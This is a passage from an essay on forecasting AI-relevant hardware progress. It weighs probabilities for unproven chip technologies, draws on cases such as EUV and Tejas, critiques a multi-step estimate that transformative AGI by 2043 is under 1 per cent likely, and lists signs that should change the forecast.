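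Technologies with a production date should be given a higher probability, but still below 100 per cent. Intel planned a fast processor called Tejas for 2004 but cancelled it in May of that year. According to TechSpot, an early sample had a power rating of 150 watts at 2.8 GHz, compared with about 84 watts for an existing Pentium 4 at the same speed.

The unproven gain usually has several sources, and each needs its own probability. Suppose the 2.4-fold gain in the worked example consists of 1.5-fold from ordinary engineering, with an 80 per cent chance of success, and 1.6-fold from a laboratory technology, with a 30 per cent chance. If algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year after 2036, the possible delays are:

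| Outcome | Delay | Probability if independent | Probability if the laboratory technology needs the engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | None | 24% | 30% |
| Only the engineering succeeds | 0.7 years | 56% | 50% |
| Only the laboratory technology succeeds | 0.6 years | 6% | 0% |
| Both fail | 1.3 years | 14% | 20% |

The average delay is 0.6 years in both cases because the delay from losing both gains is the sum of the two separate delays. Correlation makes the best and worst outcomes more likely, so a forecaster needs to account for it only when publishing a range.

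A technology may also arrive late. If a developer promises it for 2033 and it takes three times as long as planned, as EUV did, it will arrive in 2047, which is the same as failure for a forecast that ends in 2036.

### Whether some new technology always arrives

Many people in the chip industry would call these probabilities too low. AnandTech's *Looking to the Future* quotes an industry roadmap report which notes that people have predicted the end of Moore's law every five to ten years since the 1980s. According to the report, the trend survived because a new method of scaling replaced each one that ran out.

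Chipmakers have kept making progress before when an expected technology was late or a known problem had no solution yet. The industry's 1999 roadmap described a "red brick wall" of unsolved problems that could block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the possible date up to 2003. One of the main problems was current leaking through the insulation under the gate, which high-k materials later reduced. When EUV was late, engineers got older deep ultraviolet machines to print much finer patterns, which VerWey explains made EUV less urgent. A forecaster in 1997 who assumed that progress required EUV would have been 15 years too pessimistic about transistor density.

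The argument also accounts for a weakness in the procedure. Steps 2 and 3 count only gains whose source is already known. A forecaster who applied them in 1997, 2007 or 2017 would have labelled much of the following decade's progress unproven, although most of it did occur.

The number of transistors per chip kept rising, but clock speeds stopped rising in 2004, and Asterisk reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. People who say the trend always continues tend to be thinking of transistor counts. Replacement methods can also be more expensive. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 printing steps on the older machines and nine with EUV, so density kept rising while the work on each wafer grew. A technology that keeps density rising may therefore do much less to lower prices.

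The history is also weak evidence about the rate of progress, because new technologies would have arrived whether hardware improved 1.4-fold or 1.2-fold a year. Over a decade, the faster rate makes hardware 29 times as good, compared with only 6.2 times at the slower rate. The argument gives good reason to expect further progress, but it doesn't justify assuming the full 2.4-fold or 14-fold gain.

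### Whether many required steps make success unlikely

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, reach a far more pessimistic conclusion by multiplying the probabilities of ten events, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones happen. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour, which is a stricter standard than an economic effect as large as the industrial revolution's.

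| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Industry massively expands chip and power production | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI does not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
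| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The running-cost and production events have a combined probability of 7.4 per cent. If both were certain, the forecast's final probability would be 5.4 per cent, so they account for about half of the forecast's pessimism on a log scale.

The running-cost estimate depends on how much computation the brain does, as well as on chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central estimate. In a discussion of the paper, Sanders said he would be open to a lower figure. Lowering it by a factor of 10 or 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 per cent estimate and raise the final result to between 0.6 and 0.9 per cent.

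They are also very sceptical about replacements for the transistor. They multiply probabilities of 20, 5 and 30 per cent to get a chance of about 0.3 per cent that one will matter by 2043. Sanders studied such devices for his doctorate in applied physics, which gives the estimate some weight. They are much more hopeful about ordinary chips. The paper considers a future chip 100 times as cost-effective as the H100, which would take almost 14 years to reach if cost-effectiveness improved 1.4-fold a year.

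Critics replied that the ten events are correlated. Cheaper AI, for example, would encourage companies to build more chip factories, so success at one step makes success at another more likely. Correlation alone does not invalidate the calculation, because the probability that A and B both happen is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they estimated each event's probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and that their 46 per cent for chip and power production would otherwise be much lower.

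In practice, people find it hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely events have already happened. The 70 per cent for war rests largely on the risk of a conflict over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A critic objected that Taiwan would matter less if chip production had expanded massively elsewhere. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might rely too much on where factories are today.

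A more basic objection is that the events are not all necessary. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips, and plentiful chips can make up for poor algorithms. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring every number to be above its average. If the numbers are independent and symmetrically distributed, all five exceed their averages about 3 per cent of the time (0.5^5), but their sum exceeds its average half the time. Compute forecasts have this structure because spending, hardware and algorithms multiply, and only their product has to reach the target.

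The list also includes five events that could derail progress but none that could put it back on track. Another critic suggested three: an international race to build AGI, scientific breakthroughs from an early and expensive AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5 per cent chance of putting progress back on track, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95^3), and the final result rises from 0.4 to about 14.5 per cent. If each has a 1 per cent chance, the final result is still about 3.3 per cent. Those chances are guesses, and making up a shortfall of decades is harder than causing a delay. But the response to the criticism accepted that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

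Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives the chance that a single hardware technology succeeds, but it understates the chance that at least one of several competing technologies does. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography needed a working machine, masks, light-sensitive chemicals and measuring equipment, and failure to develop any one of these could have stopped it. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being ready within a decade, the chance that all four would be ready was 41 per cent. In 1997, however, the industry was considering at least four new printing methods. If each independently had a 41 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was 88 per cent.

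The real chance was well below 88 per cent because the methods shared problems, such as printing too few wafers an hour. According to VerWey, an industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates that year, and the three methods ranked above it all failed. Experts were therefore poor at picking the winner, which is a reason to give a group of competing technologies a higher probability of success than any one of them.

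### Signs that should change the estimate

A forecaster should decide in advance which events would change H, G or the probabilities. The following events can all be observed from outside a chip company.

| Sign | Change to the estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading developer reports training one of the largest models mainly with 4-bit arithmetic | Raise G by up to 2.2-fold; in the central case, the unproven share of hardware falls from 78 to about 55 per cent |
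| A manufacturer gives a production date for stacked transistors and customers begin designs | Move their expected gain per dollar from U to G |
| SK hynix names the first memory product that will use direct bonding and orders dozens of bonding machines | Treat directly bonded memory as scheduled |
| TSMC's A14 process slips by more than a year beyond 2028 | Lower G for forecasts that end around 2030; change a 2036 forecast only slightly |
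| Chip price-performance in a fixed number format grows more slowly than 1.4-fold a year over a full generation | Lower H |
| An optical or analog processor beats current chips on a large model, with all overheads included | Raise its probability, but leave G unchanged until a manufacturer sets a date |
| A major customer or funder withdraws, as Intel did from 450-millimetre wafers | Lower the probability sharply |
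| Test chips use far more power than planned, as Tejas did | Treat the expected gain as unproven even if it has a date |
| Engineers extend an older method, as they did when EUV was late | Delay the new technology, but keep most of the density trend |

A manufacturer can meet an announced date without producing the expected gain. ASML promised that its High-NA machines would support volume manufacturing in 2025–2026. According to Yen's *EUV lithography*, the machines became available in 2024. Intel used them in volume production within the promised period, but only for selected layers of a laptop processor. A compute forecast should instead track when large AI processors made with the new technology go on sale at a price that gives buyers more computation per dollar.
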